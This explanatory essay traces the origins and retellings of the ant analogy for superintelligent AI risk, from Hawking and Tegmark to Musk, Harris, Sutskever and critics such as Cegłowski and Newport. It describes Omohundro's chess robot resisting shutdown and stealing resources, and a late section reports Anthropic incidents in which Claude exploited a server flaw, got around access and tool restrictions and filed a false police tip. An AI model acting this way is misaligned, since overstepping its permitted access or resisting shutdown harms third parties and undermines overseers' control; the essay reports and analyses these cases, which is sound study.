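# Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk's ant analogy for the risk from superintelligent AI

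## What did Stephen Hawking say about AI and ants?

People building a dam or a road will destroy an anthill in their way, even if they don't hate ants. In the ant analogy, an AI far more capable than people might treat humanity the same way. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version in October 2015, about a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. The entrepreneur Elon Musk made the same point in 2018 with the example of a road.

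Hawking was talking about superintelligent AI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" in a 2014 book. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quotes his definition of it as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field.

The other idea in Hawking's remark is alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. The match can fail even when a system follows its instructions exactly. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who tells an obedient car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and who arrives quickly but covered in vomit and chased by helicopters.

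### The Reddit session

Hawking made the remark in an "Ask Me Anything" session on the discussion site Reddit, where the public puts questions to a guest. These sessions usually run live for about an hour, but a motor neurone disease had left Hawking paralysed and he communicated through a computer, so his ran in two parts. Users could first post questions from 27 July to 4 August 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?*, and vote for the ones they liked. Hawking would then pick the questions he felt able to answer and the moderators would post his replies, as Darrow (2015) explained in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*.

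Hawking's answers came out on 8 October. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) counted 11 answers and more than 9,000 questions. WIRED, which, with Nokia, ran the campaign behind the session, reported over nine thousand comments in its press release on PR Newswire, *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015). "Comments" is probably more accurate, since Reddit users also reply to one another. A few of the answers were about songs and films, but the main subject was AI. In January, Hawking, Musk and others had signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI systems robust and beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the year before, drafted the letter.

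Hawking had also told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and many people thought he was predicting a robot uprising. Several of the Reddit questions were based on that impression.

### The teacher's question

Hawking mentioned ants in a reply to someone who taught AI, machine learning and robotics. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange in full. The teacher's classes always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", after the films about murderous machines. The teacher argued that the media exaggerated the danger, and that the real danger was that AI, like any complex and half-understood program, can do something unexpected in a rare situation its programmers did not foresee. In the teacher's view, such software has no motives, sentience or evil morality, and ruthlessly optimises a function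 that people wrote.

Students who had read about Hawking's and Musk's warnings kept challenging the teacher's view, so the teacher asked Hawking how he would explain his own beliefs to the class and whether the two views could be reconciled. The teacher also asked whether it was naive to discount "evil AI" and what morals to teach students interested in the field.

Reprints tended to shorten the question. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) reduces it to "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?", which makes the answer look like a reply to science fiction. But Hawking was answering a specialist who had already rejected the science fiction and had a different explanation of what could go wrong.

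### The dam and the anthill

Hawking first agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. He then wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a superintelligent AI will be very good at achieving its goals, and if those goals are not aligned with ours, "we're in trouble".

Hawking and the teacher agree about malice but differ about competence, although Hawking did not draw attention to the difference. The teacher worried that a program would meet a case nobody had planned for and get it wrong. Better engineering should make such failures rarer. In Hawking's bad case, nothing malfunctions. The system achieves its goals very well, and the more capable it is, the worse the result for anyone whose interests those goals leave out. The two views can probably be reconciled by looking at the function that people wrote for the system to optimise. If they forget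 to include something they care about, a weak optimiser may cause a nuisance where a very strong one causes a disaster. Hawking used an image instead of spelling this out.

"You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice," Hawking wrote, but if you run a hydroelectric green energy project and there is an anthill in the region you are about to flood, it is "too bad for the ants".

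The hydroelectric project in Hawking's example would produce clean power. Most readers would approve of that aim, so they cannot blame the harm on bad intentions. Killing the ants does not help the project and is only a side effect of flooding the land. The person in charge is indifferent to the ants, which means giving their interests no weight rather than wishing them harm. Hawking then put people in the ants' role: "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants."

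Hawking finished with the teacher's last question, about what to tell students. He said they should think about how to ensure that AI has a beneficial use as well as how to create it. People who quote only the ant analogy tend to miss this advice. It was meant for future engineers, and it makes sense only if their work can change the outcome.

### What the other answers add

The dam story doesn't explain why an AI's projects would affect the places and things that people need. An anthill is in danger only if it happens to lie in the flood zone. A biologist in the same session raised a similar objection with Hawking. The biologist wrote that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured reproduction, and asked why an AI, which would have no such history, should be expected to be interested in taking over.

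Hawking agreed that people should avoid assuming an AI will have the sort of goals that evolved creatures have, and that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he said an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step toward whatever goals it had. This could cause problems for the humans whose resources it takes. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals because they help with almost any other aim. Hawking gave the same reply to another user, who had asked whether an AI would have the basic drives of living things.

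Hawking thought a creature could clearly become more intelligent than its creator, since humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. He focused on the point at which AI becomes better than people at designing AI, because it could then improve itself repeatedly without human help. The result might be an "intelligence explosion" that ends in machines whose intelligence "exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

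The ant comparison indicates the size of the capability gap, which is how far one kind of agent exceeds another in what it can understand and do. The dam story depends on a gap so large that nobody in charge of a reservoir has to bargain with ants or worry about what they will do next.

Hawking was much less definite about timing, and he put no probability on humanity ending up in the position of the ants. When a recent graduate in AI asked whether he was warning about current techniques or the distant future, he said the distant future. He said researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and he told readers to distrust anyone who claimed to know that it would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. He thought that when it did come, it would likely be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". He wanted research on how to make it beneficial to start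 at once because the work might take decades.

### Where the wording came from

The idea that an AI could harm people without malice had been in print for years. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, without the ant comparison, that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a long blog post of 27 January 2015, used ants for a different purpose, to show how little the weaker party would understand, and did not describe them being flooded (Urban, 2015). Urban drew the intelligence of different creatures as a staircase and put imaginary machines on the steps above humans. A machine on the second-highest step "would be to us as we are to ants". It could spend years trying to teach people the simplest part of what it knew, and fail.

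Tegmark's *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), an essay from the same month, includes both the dam and the anthill. He wrote it for the website Edge, which had asked nearly 200 people what they thought about machines that think. The collection was online by 21 January, when Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) pointed readers to it. Tegmark listed ill-informed views about AI, including the reassurance that AI is not intrinsically malevolent. He called this correct, but added that an AI's goals may one day clash with yours. He wrote that humans don't generally hate ants, but if we want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, "too bad for the ants". This is the earliest dated version found so far, more than eight months older than Hawking's answer.

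Tegmark told a fuller version, very close to Hawking's, to the journalist David Pogue, who printed it in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* for the October 2015 issue of Scientific American. The listener is "in charge of" a hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, and there is an anthill in the flood zone. The listener is not "an evil ant-killer" but has goals that "weren't aligned" with those of the ants. Tegmark even ended with the hope that we can design AI so that we don't end up as those ants. Pogue's column based on the same conversation, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), was on a blog by 22 September, so Tegmark had very probably told the story in this form at least two weeks before Hawking's answers appeared.

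The version Pogue printed is harsher in one respect, because the person in charge discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and goes ahead, having decided that the ants don't matter. Hawking did not say whether anyone had looked, so in his version the ants may be flooded without anyone having made a decision about them. When Undark retold the story in 2017 and credited it to Hawking, the engineers "don't care or even notice".

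Hawking was connected to Tegmark through the Future of Life Institute, where Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board. Four days after Hawking's answers came out, Tegmark posted the ones about AI on the institute's website. Besides the ants, the two men shared the thought that thinking machines could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humankind, which ends Tegmark's Edge essay. Hawking's advice against leaving the research until "the night before the first strong AI is switched on" also closely resembles a passage on the Future of Life Institute page, in which programmers drinking Red Bull flip the switch.

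That undated page contains the ant passage twice. One copy matches Hawking's answer almost word for word, and the other follows the Edge essay. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI, repeats Hawking's sentence about the hydroelectric project almost unchanged, with "ant hater" in place of "evil ant-hater". In a video interview after the book came out, Tegmark told the story again in the first person and added an example of a large intelligence gap that does no harm. Babies live with much smarter parents, and it works out because the parents' goals fit the child's so well.

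Judging by the dates, the image probably came from Tegmark, but it is unclear who first wrote the sentences that appeared under Hawking's name. Hawking may have borrowed a colleague's example, Tegmark or someone else at the institute may have helped draft the answer, or the two men may have worked out the wording together. Hawking's answer is the earliest dated text that contains the full "evil ant-hater" sentence.

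The passage about the dam and the anthill reappears in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, in the chapter on whether artificial intelligence will outsmart us, in nearly the same words as on Reddit. Hawking left the book unfinished when he died in March 2018. His colleagues, family and estate completed it, drawing on his essays, lectures and speeches, and it came out that October.

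## How did Elon Musk retell it, and how did both versions spread?

Musk told the road version in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Chris Paine's documentary about AI. The film came out in April 2018, a few weeks after Hawking's death, and ends with a dedication to him. Tegmark and Urban, who had both used ants as an analogy in writing about AI in January 2015, also appear in it. Musk may have got the analogy from one of them or from Hawking, but he named no source when he used it.

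### The road and the anthill

Musk gives his version in the film *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), according to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for the theatrical cut. "AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity," he says. If people stand between an AI and its goal, it will destroy them "as a matter of course without even thinking about it", with no hard feelings. He compares this to people building a road who come to an anthill. They don't hate ants; they are just building a road, "and so goodbye anthill".

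Paine put these lines straight after a remark by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. Russell asks viewers to imagine giving a machine an objective, like curing cancer, and then discovering that its way of doing so conflicts with many other things they care about. Musk's lines leave out this conflict, which is close to what Hawking meant by goals that are not aligned with ours.

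Other people also give Hawking's advice, and quoting only Musk leaves out what they say. After the anthill analogy, Tegmark warns against dismissing the problem because it may be decades away. Russell then says that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the best-known nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms. A younger physicist, Leo Szilard, read this the next morning, got annoyed, and within months had worked out how to make a nuclear chain reaction. Tegmark concludes that if it will take 20 years to learn how to keep AI beneficial, the work should start today.

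A moment later Musk adds, "We have five years," but doesn't say what will happen then. He also says he is one hundred percent sure that digital superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime, though Hawking had told readers to distrust anyone who claimed to know this.

### The immortal dictator

Musk also has the last interview line in the film, where he describes a different danger. He says the least scary future he can think of is one in which many people have access to AI, because a single company or small group with a godlike superintelligence could take over the world. Unlike a human dictator, an AI would not die, so people would be left with "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

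A dictator needs subjects to rule, but the road builder has no use for the ants. Spreading AI widely might stop one group from seizing power, but an anthill is no safer with many road builders than with one. Musk's other proposal in the film, that people will have to "either merge with AI or be left behind", fits the anthill analogy better because it would narrow the gap in capability between people and AI.

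Musk paid for the film to stream free over its opening weekend. GeekWire reported that the 78-minute documentary premiered on the night of Thursday, 5 April, and would be free through Sunday. In a statement that Digital Trends printed, Musk called AI a subject "we should be paying close attention to" and said it was important for a lot of people to see the film. That Saturday he tweeted that it had drawn 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018).

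Musk gave that figure himself, and it probably overstates how many people heard about the anthill, because that part comes about two thirds of the way through the dialogue list. One Slashdot commenter complained that the stream froze around the ninth minute.

### How the road differs from the dam

Hawking and Musk agree that a superintelligent AI could do terrible harm without hating anyone. Hawking says people are in trouble if the AI's goals are not aligned with theirs, and Musk says an AI will destroy humanity if humanity is in its way, but neither says these conditions will be met.

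But the two versions have different conditions. Hawking's condition is a fault in the AI, which engineers can try to prevent. Musk's is only that the AI has a goal and people are in the way. People would sometimes be in the way of a well-aligned AI's goals too, but it would go around them. Musk doesn't mention this possibility. He also says the AI would destroy humanity as a matter of course, whereas Hawking's "in trouble" includes many outcomes short of destruction. Musk's claim is therefore stronger, and whether it follows from the behaviour of road builders depends on premises he left unstated.

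Hawking left open whether anyone thinks about the ants, but in Musk's version the AI acts "without even thinking about it". This makes more sense if Musk meant that the AI would give people's interests no weight, rather than that it would literally not think about them. A system far more capable than any human would presumably know that it shared the planet with billions of people.

The road is also a plainer image than the dam. Few people have run a hydroelectric project, but nearly everyone uses roads, and Musk's "we" includes all of them. Musk dropped the green energy, which in Hawking's version makes it hard to blame the harm on a bad purpose. He also dropped Hawking's closing request not to put humanity in the ants' position and his suggestion about what students should work on, and ended instead with the destruction of the anthill.

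### What Musk said later

By November 2018 Musk was using apes for the comparison, in an interview for the television series "Axios on HBO" that CleanTechnica's *Elon Axios Interview* (2018) covered on 26 November. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when Homo sapiens became much smarter than the other primates, "it pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He added that very few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and that they live in zoos or in narrowly bounded stretches of jungle, which he likened to big cages. He called this "one possible outcome for us".

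The apes are in some ways a better comparison than the ants. Musk was describing something that had already happened, and his comparison explains why the weaker party gets in the way. The apes lost their land because a cleverer species kept spreading and wanted the same places, whereas the anthill is in the path of the road by bad luck. The outcome is milder for the apes, though, since they are still alive.

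Musk returned to the anthill at least once, in a New York Times podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher. The newspaper published the episode on 28 September 2020 with a subtitle that summed up his point, "A.I. Doesn't Need to Hate Us to Destroy Us" (The New York Times, *Elon Musk*, 2020). According to a blogger's transcript (Tony, in *Elon Musk Podcast*), Swisher reminded Musk that he had once told her AI would treat people like house cats, and had later switched to anthills. She recalled him saying that nobody kicks over an anthill unless they are "kind of a jerk", but that people making a highway just roll over it. She asked which metaphor fit now.

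In 2020, Musk repeated the analogy, saying that an AI going in a particular direction would roll over people in its way, as people roll over an anthill in the way of a road. But he added, "It's a risk not a prediction." This was an important qualification, because his "will" in the 2018 film could be read as a forecast. It also brought him back close to Hawking, who had put no probability on the bad outcome either.

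In the following years Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, and became more optimistic about the technology. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported in July that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for people, and that he would still want to be there to see it if it turned out badly.

Musk explained the basis for his hopes in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 5 February 2026. He did not expect people to stay "in control of something that is vastly more intelligent than humans". He said it would be foolish to assume that anyone could keep control of machine intelligence if there were a million times more of it than biological intelligence, but people could try to give it the right values. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with this aim would be curious about how humanity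 develops and so would want to keep it going. He called Mars rather boring because it is a bunch of rocks, and said "we're more interesting than rocks".

Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they are not helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk answered that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them, although they could. In 2018 he had used the small habitats of apes as a warning, but here he used much the same fact as reassurance.

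Patel then asked why an AI would keep humans when it could turn the same atoms into something more interesting. Musk replied that by wiping out humanity, the AI would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and lose everything it could learn from watching people. He admitted that these were "only probabilities" and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

In terms of the analogy, Musk was hoping for a road builder who finds ants fascinating, and such a person might well move the road. But people who are fascinated by ants also keep them in glass tanks, because someone can be curious about a creature without caring how its life goes. The argument about what an AI would give up by sparing people is probably stronger than the one about curiosity, because it would apply to an AI with almost any goal, as long as the AI gave people some small weight.

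Musk gave up on human control even more plainly in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, released on 23 July 2026. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he was asked whether humans would still be in charge in ten years. He thought it unlikely, and again brought up chimpanzees, who could hardly be in charge of humans. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He said the risk was "not zero" but gave no new figure, then began talking about the heat death of the universe.

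Musk saw no way to stop AI and was not sure he would press a stop button if there were one, since he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," he said. He still backed a proposal for a regulator and wanted leading companies to review one another's models. But his attitude had changed a lot since he paid for a film to get people's attention, and it was even further from that of Hawking, whose advice to students assumed that their work could decide the outcome.

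### How the press reported them

In 2015 The Independent left out Hawking's complaint about the media and ran its story under a headline saying AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". Hawking had not used those words about the ants. The article was otherwise fairly careful. It quoted the dam passage in full, made clear that the killing would be accidental, and included his doubts about timing and his call for research. The headline also mentioned ants, so even people who read nothing else would have learned that this was not the usual story about robots that want to kill people.

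Musk's anthill analogy got less attention in 2018. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* led with the dictator and mentioned the ants further down. Fox Business' *Elon Musk* had a headline about "god-like" AI ruling humanity and left the anthill until the end. Ducharme's (2018) Fortune article, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, focused on Frankenstein because Musk had tweeted the Mary Shelley line that opens the film: "You are my creator, but I am your master". Ducharme quoted the dictator line but not the ants. GeekWire did the same and called the dictator line "the money quote".

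Some of these reports also changed Musk's meaning. Ducharme wrote that whoever develops the superintelligence could become the immortal dictator, but in the film it is the AI that cannot die. GeekWire described the danger as "an evil but superintelligent computer", although Musk says in the film that AI doesn't have to be evil.

Live Science made a subtler mistake. It quoted the dictator passage first, then wrote that "this hypothetical AI-dictator" would not even have to be evil, and followed with the anthill analogy. In the theatrical cut, the anthill remark comes long before the dictator remark, and the two are about different things. Joined together, they describe a dictator that destroys people without giving them any thought, and readers miss the idea that an AI might have no interest in ruling anyone.

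Reporters preferred the dictator phrase, probably because it was new and had a villain, while the anthill analogy was by then at least three years old. Some of the audience noticed the ants, though. One commenter on Slashdot suggested building respect for "the creators" into an AI to stop it from treating people like "the film's example of an anthill in the path of a highway".

### Other speakers and other animals

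Between Hawking's answer and Musk's film, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris featured ants prominently in a 2016 TED talk (Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*). He said that people don't hate ants and sometimes even step over them on the sidewalk to avoid harming them, a concession that Hawking's and Musk's versions lack. But when ants seriously conflict with a human goal, such as constructing a building like the one he was speaking in, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He feared that machines, conscious or not, might one day treat people with similar disregard.

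Harris also argued that speed alone could open up the capability gap. Even an AI no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, he said, could do some 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week, because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. The arithmetic is right if thinking would speed up as much as the circuits do, but that is a large assumption, because a researcher who has to wait for an experiment gains little from thinking faster.

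Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar comparison using a highway, but with animals in general instead of ants. He made it in *iHuman*, a documentary by Tonje Hessen Schei that premiered in Amsterdam in November 2019. The transcript that accompanies Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)* does not name the speakers, but the passage also appears in The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023), a video of Sutskever's interviews from the film. Sutskever said that humans are very fond of animals but don't consult them about a new highway: "we are not asking the animals for permission". He expected the relationship between people and truly autonomous AIs to be like this "by default".

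Sutskever's version is in one way more troubling than Musk's, because it suggests that an AI with some warmth towards people might still not be safe. The road builder in Musk's film appearance feels nothing about ants, while Sutskever's highway builders are fond of animals but build anyway, without giving them a say in the decision.

Sutskever also differed from Hawking on why an AI would compete with people. Hawking had pointed to instrumental goals, while Sutskever thought that if people failed to program the first such systems correctly, natural selection would favour the ones that put their own survival first. He did not think this was inevitable, and he wanted several countries to build the technology together because a race could leave too little time for safety.

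One page carrying Harris's talk lists just over 5 million views, and a copy of the Guardian video shows about 650,000. These counts don't show whether the analogy changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would have to give some people the argument with the analogy and others the same argument without it, then compare what they believe afterwards.

The anecdotal evidence is mixed. One Slashdot reader tried to work out how to save humanity from the fate of the anthill, while another dismissed the whole film as fearmongering. Harris told his audience that most of them would find his scenario "kind of cool" instead of frightening, and admitted that he couldn't muster the right emotional response either.

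## What does the analogy argue, and which premises does it need?

People use the ant analogy in two ways. One is to answer the claim that machines can't be dangerous because they can't be evil. A single case of serious harm without malice refutes that claim, and a dam builder flooding an anthill is such a case. This argument doesn't depend on how closely people resemble ants or an AI resembles a dam builder.

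The analogy can also be used to forecast disaster, as Musk seemed to do in the 2018 film. This forecast needs four premises: the AI is far more powerful than people, it pursues goals, those goals conflict with human survival, and it gives people's interests too little weight to change its plans. If any of these is false, AI might still be dangerous, but for some other reason.

Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the forecast. Suppose you give the first premise an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise an 80% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured these chances.

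### The price of moving a nest

Suppose a dam planner finds an ants' nest in the area to be flooded, and a contractor offers to move it for $500. The dam will produce the same power either way. A planner who places no value on ants will keep the money and flood the nest, while one who values the nest at more than $500 will pay the contractor. If *w* is the most the planner would pay to save the nest and *c* is the cost of sparing it, the ants survive when *w* is greater than *c*.

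These two planners can be equally intelligent and want the same dam. A planner who would pay $300 also floods the nest, so the ants can die even if the planner cares about them a little, as in Sutskever's highway example.

Intelligence matters mostly because it changes the cost of saving the nest. A cleverer planner might find a way to move the nest for $200, and would then save it if willing to pay $300. But a cleverer planner might also think of so many uses for the surrounding land that no cheap place is left for a nest. In either case, a planner who places no value on ants won't spend anything on them.

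Musk argued in 2026 that an AI would gain almost nothing by wiping people out, which amounts to saying that *c* is tiny. If he is right, people would need only a tiny *w* to survive, though it would still have to be greater than zero.

### Cats, emus and power

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued against worrying about superintelligence in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. In the text on his website, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he accepts that no physical law limits intelligence to the human level. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out.

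But Cegłowski doubted that intelligence brings control. One of his examples in Idle Words is Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his career studying feline behaviour and still be unable to persuade an unwilling cat to go in. Cegłowski anticipated the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replied that an AI would also have no body at first and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. Einstein could grab the cat, but he would be using force rather than intelligence, and the cat might put up a good fight. Cegłowski's last example is the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s. In his telling, the emus scattered and won, even though the soldiers chased them with machine guns mounted on trucks.

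These examples show that a clever creature can't always make a less clever one do what it wants. But the dam builder doesn't want the ants to do anything, and flooding an animal's home is much easier than getting a cat into a carrier unhurt. The emus survived a small campaign that Australia soon abandoned, and they might have done worse if the whole country had wanted their land for a reservoir.

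Cegłowski's point about bodies is better, at least for a new AI that depends on people to carry out its plans. Since 2016, though, developers have reduced this protection by letting AI systems use websites and run commands on computers by themselves.

He also argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation more than to individual minds. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, they would need centuries to make microchips again. Building a dam also takes cement, trucks and the work of thousands of people. An AI would therefore need its own industry, or control of ours, before it had the kind of power over people that people have over ants. This is probably the best reason to think the transition would be slow enough for people to notice.

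Some critics of the doom forecast accept the power premise. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The reviewer complains that the book leaves some of its assumptions undefended, but agrees that a superintelligence "could probably kill us" and considers this the book's strongest argument.

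### Can anyone build it?

In September 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was resigning. Coxon said that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Other Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people.

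The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that neither company can create such a thing. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that if one is, many key innovations are still missing. In his view, making large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) larger won't be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport called this a "rhetorical crutch", because it lets people discuss science fiction without dealing with the technical details.

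Newport supported this view in an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by noting that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos. That is no longer true. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

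Engineers had no blueprint for a machine that could program before they built one, so the lack of a blueprint for superintelligence is weaker evidence against it than Newport suggests. This doesn't prove that AI can design a superintelligence, and he may be right that language models will stop short of one.

Newport also wrote that he would start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinced him that we were close to cloning dinosaurs. Waiting is sensible if a paddock is quick to build, but Hawking thought AI safety research might take decades.

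Newport does think the pursuit of superintelligence is harmful. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames reckless OpenAI experiments for that summer's hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe. His account has the same structure as the road version, with AI companies as the road builders and everyone else as the ants, but it doesn't require a superintelligence.

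### Why would an AI get in people's way?

Cegłowski also doubted common assumptions about an AI's goals. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, and he thought an AI might do just as little, apart from persuading people to bring it brownies. He also found it hard to believe that a complex mind would have a simple goal, and thought the AI that philosophers imagine turning everything into paper clips would more likely spend its time writing poems about them.

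In a March 2008 talk at the University of Memphis, Steve Omohundro, the AI researcher Hawking cited on Reddit, had given a reason to expect an AI to have definite goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy, and a rival could make money by selling them each leg of the trip.

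According to a theorem from economics, an agent that avoids all such traps must act as if it were maximising expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Omohundro expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and so end up close to this ideal.

But the roommate could pass this test by consistently preferring World of Warcraft to everything else. The theorem rules out inconsistent preferences but allows lazy ones. A simpler reply to Cegłowski is that companies build AI to get work done, and would retrain or scrap a system as idle as the roommate. This makes the premise about goals fairly safe, though it doesn't tell us how ambitious the goals will be.

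The next step is to explain how a harmless goal could lead to conflict with people. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) says that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Researchers now call these drives instrumental goals.

His usual example is a chess robot, which he describes most fully in a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it will try to prevent this. If it believes that its operator will keep trying, it has a reason to stop the operator permanently. More computing power would help it play better, and more money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.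 Nothing in its goal counts against theft or murder, so in terms of the dam example, the operator's *w* is zero.

Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot should protect itself and could explain it to friends, while very smart people kept arguing against it. The same reasoning also applies to the biologist's question to Hawking about why an AI would compete with people at all. The robot did not evolve, but electricity and money would still help it win at chess.

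However, the argument depends heavily on the robot's goal being to win "as many games as possible". A robot that only has to win ten games needs little more than electricity and a few hours. It might still resist being unplugged before it finished, but it would have little reason to seek money.

Even a very ambitious robot could get what it needs in several ways, and Omohundro's list includes trade as well as theft and murder. He also thought that most resources are ultimately in space, but he expected an AI to prefer resources it could get quickly, and the nearest ones are on Earth. So he made a good case that a powerful AI with an open-ended goal would want many of the things that people need. Whether people would die as a result depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them and how much weight it gives them.

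### How much weight would people get?

One objection is that people will build the AI, so they can make it care about them. Omohundro agreed that this was possible. He expected the drives to do harm unless designers countered them with "prosocial terms" in the AI's goals. He also wanted laws and ways of enforcing them, like those that restrain human sociopaths. An AI that valued human life highly enough would be like the planner who pays the contractor.

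Soares doubts that anyone knows how to do this. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and that their makers have very little ability to make them care about good things. Developers train a large language model by adjusting it until its behaviour improves, not by writing its values line by line. So they could get the behaviour they wanted in every test and still not know what the system would do once it was much more powerful.

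One of Cegłowski's objections supports Soares on this point. Cegłowski argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a moral code that would survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement. He meant this as a reason to dismiss the whole subject, but if he is right, the AI is less likely to give people enough weight.

Current systems provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that its model Claude should not have taken on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic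 said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives one example, from 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It filled in a form on the page as part of its task, with no evident wish to mislead detectives or hurt a grieving family.

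Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than some security incidents it had reported earlier, in which Claude took real offensive actions during hacking exercises. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic called Claude's behaviour misaligned but said the models had never deviated from trying to solve the exercise and had sometimes tried to stop. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but attacked anyway. Like the planner who would pay $300, the model recognised a possible harm and went ahead.

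These incidents support the modest use of the analogy, because they show that an AI can do unwanted things without evident malice. They are not direct evidence about superintelligence. Claude had not tried to acquire resources for some larger aim, and people were able to investigate and report what it had done.

### Humans who work for ants

Giving people enough weight might not keep them safe. A planner who gladly spends $500 to move a nest could still put it somewhere the ants can't live. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if ants had made humans serve them. He assumes the humans are willing and doesn't explain how the ants did it. He tells the story through seven short "memoirs" by humans who are aligned with ants in different ways.

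In one of them, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. This is a familiar kind of failure, in which a system meets its goal as stated but defeats the purpose. People can foresee the problem with an AI that makes too many paper clips, but the ants could not have foreseen the farms or understood an explanation of them afterwards.

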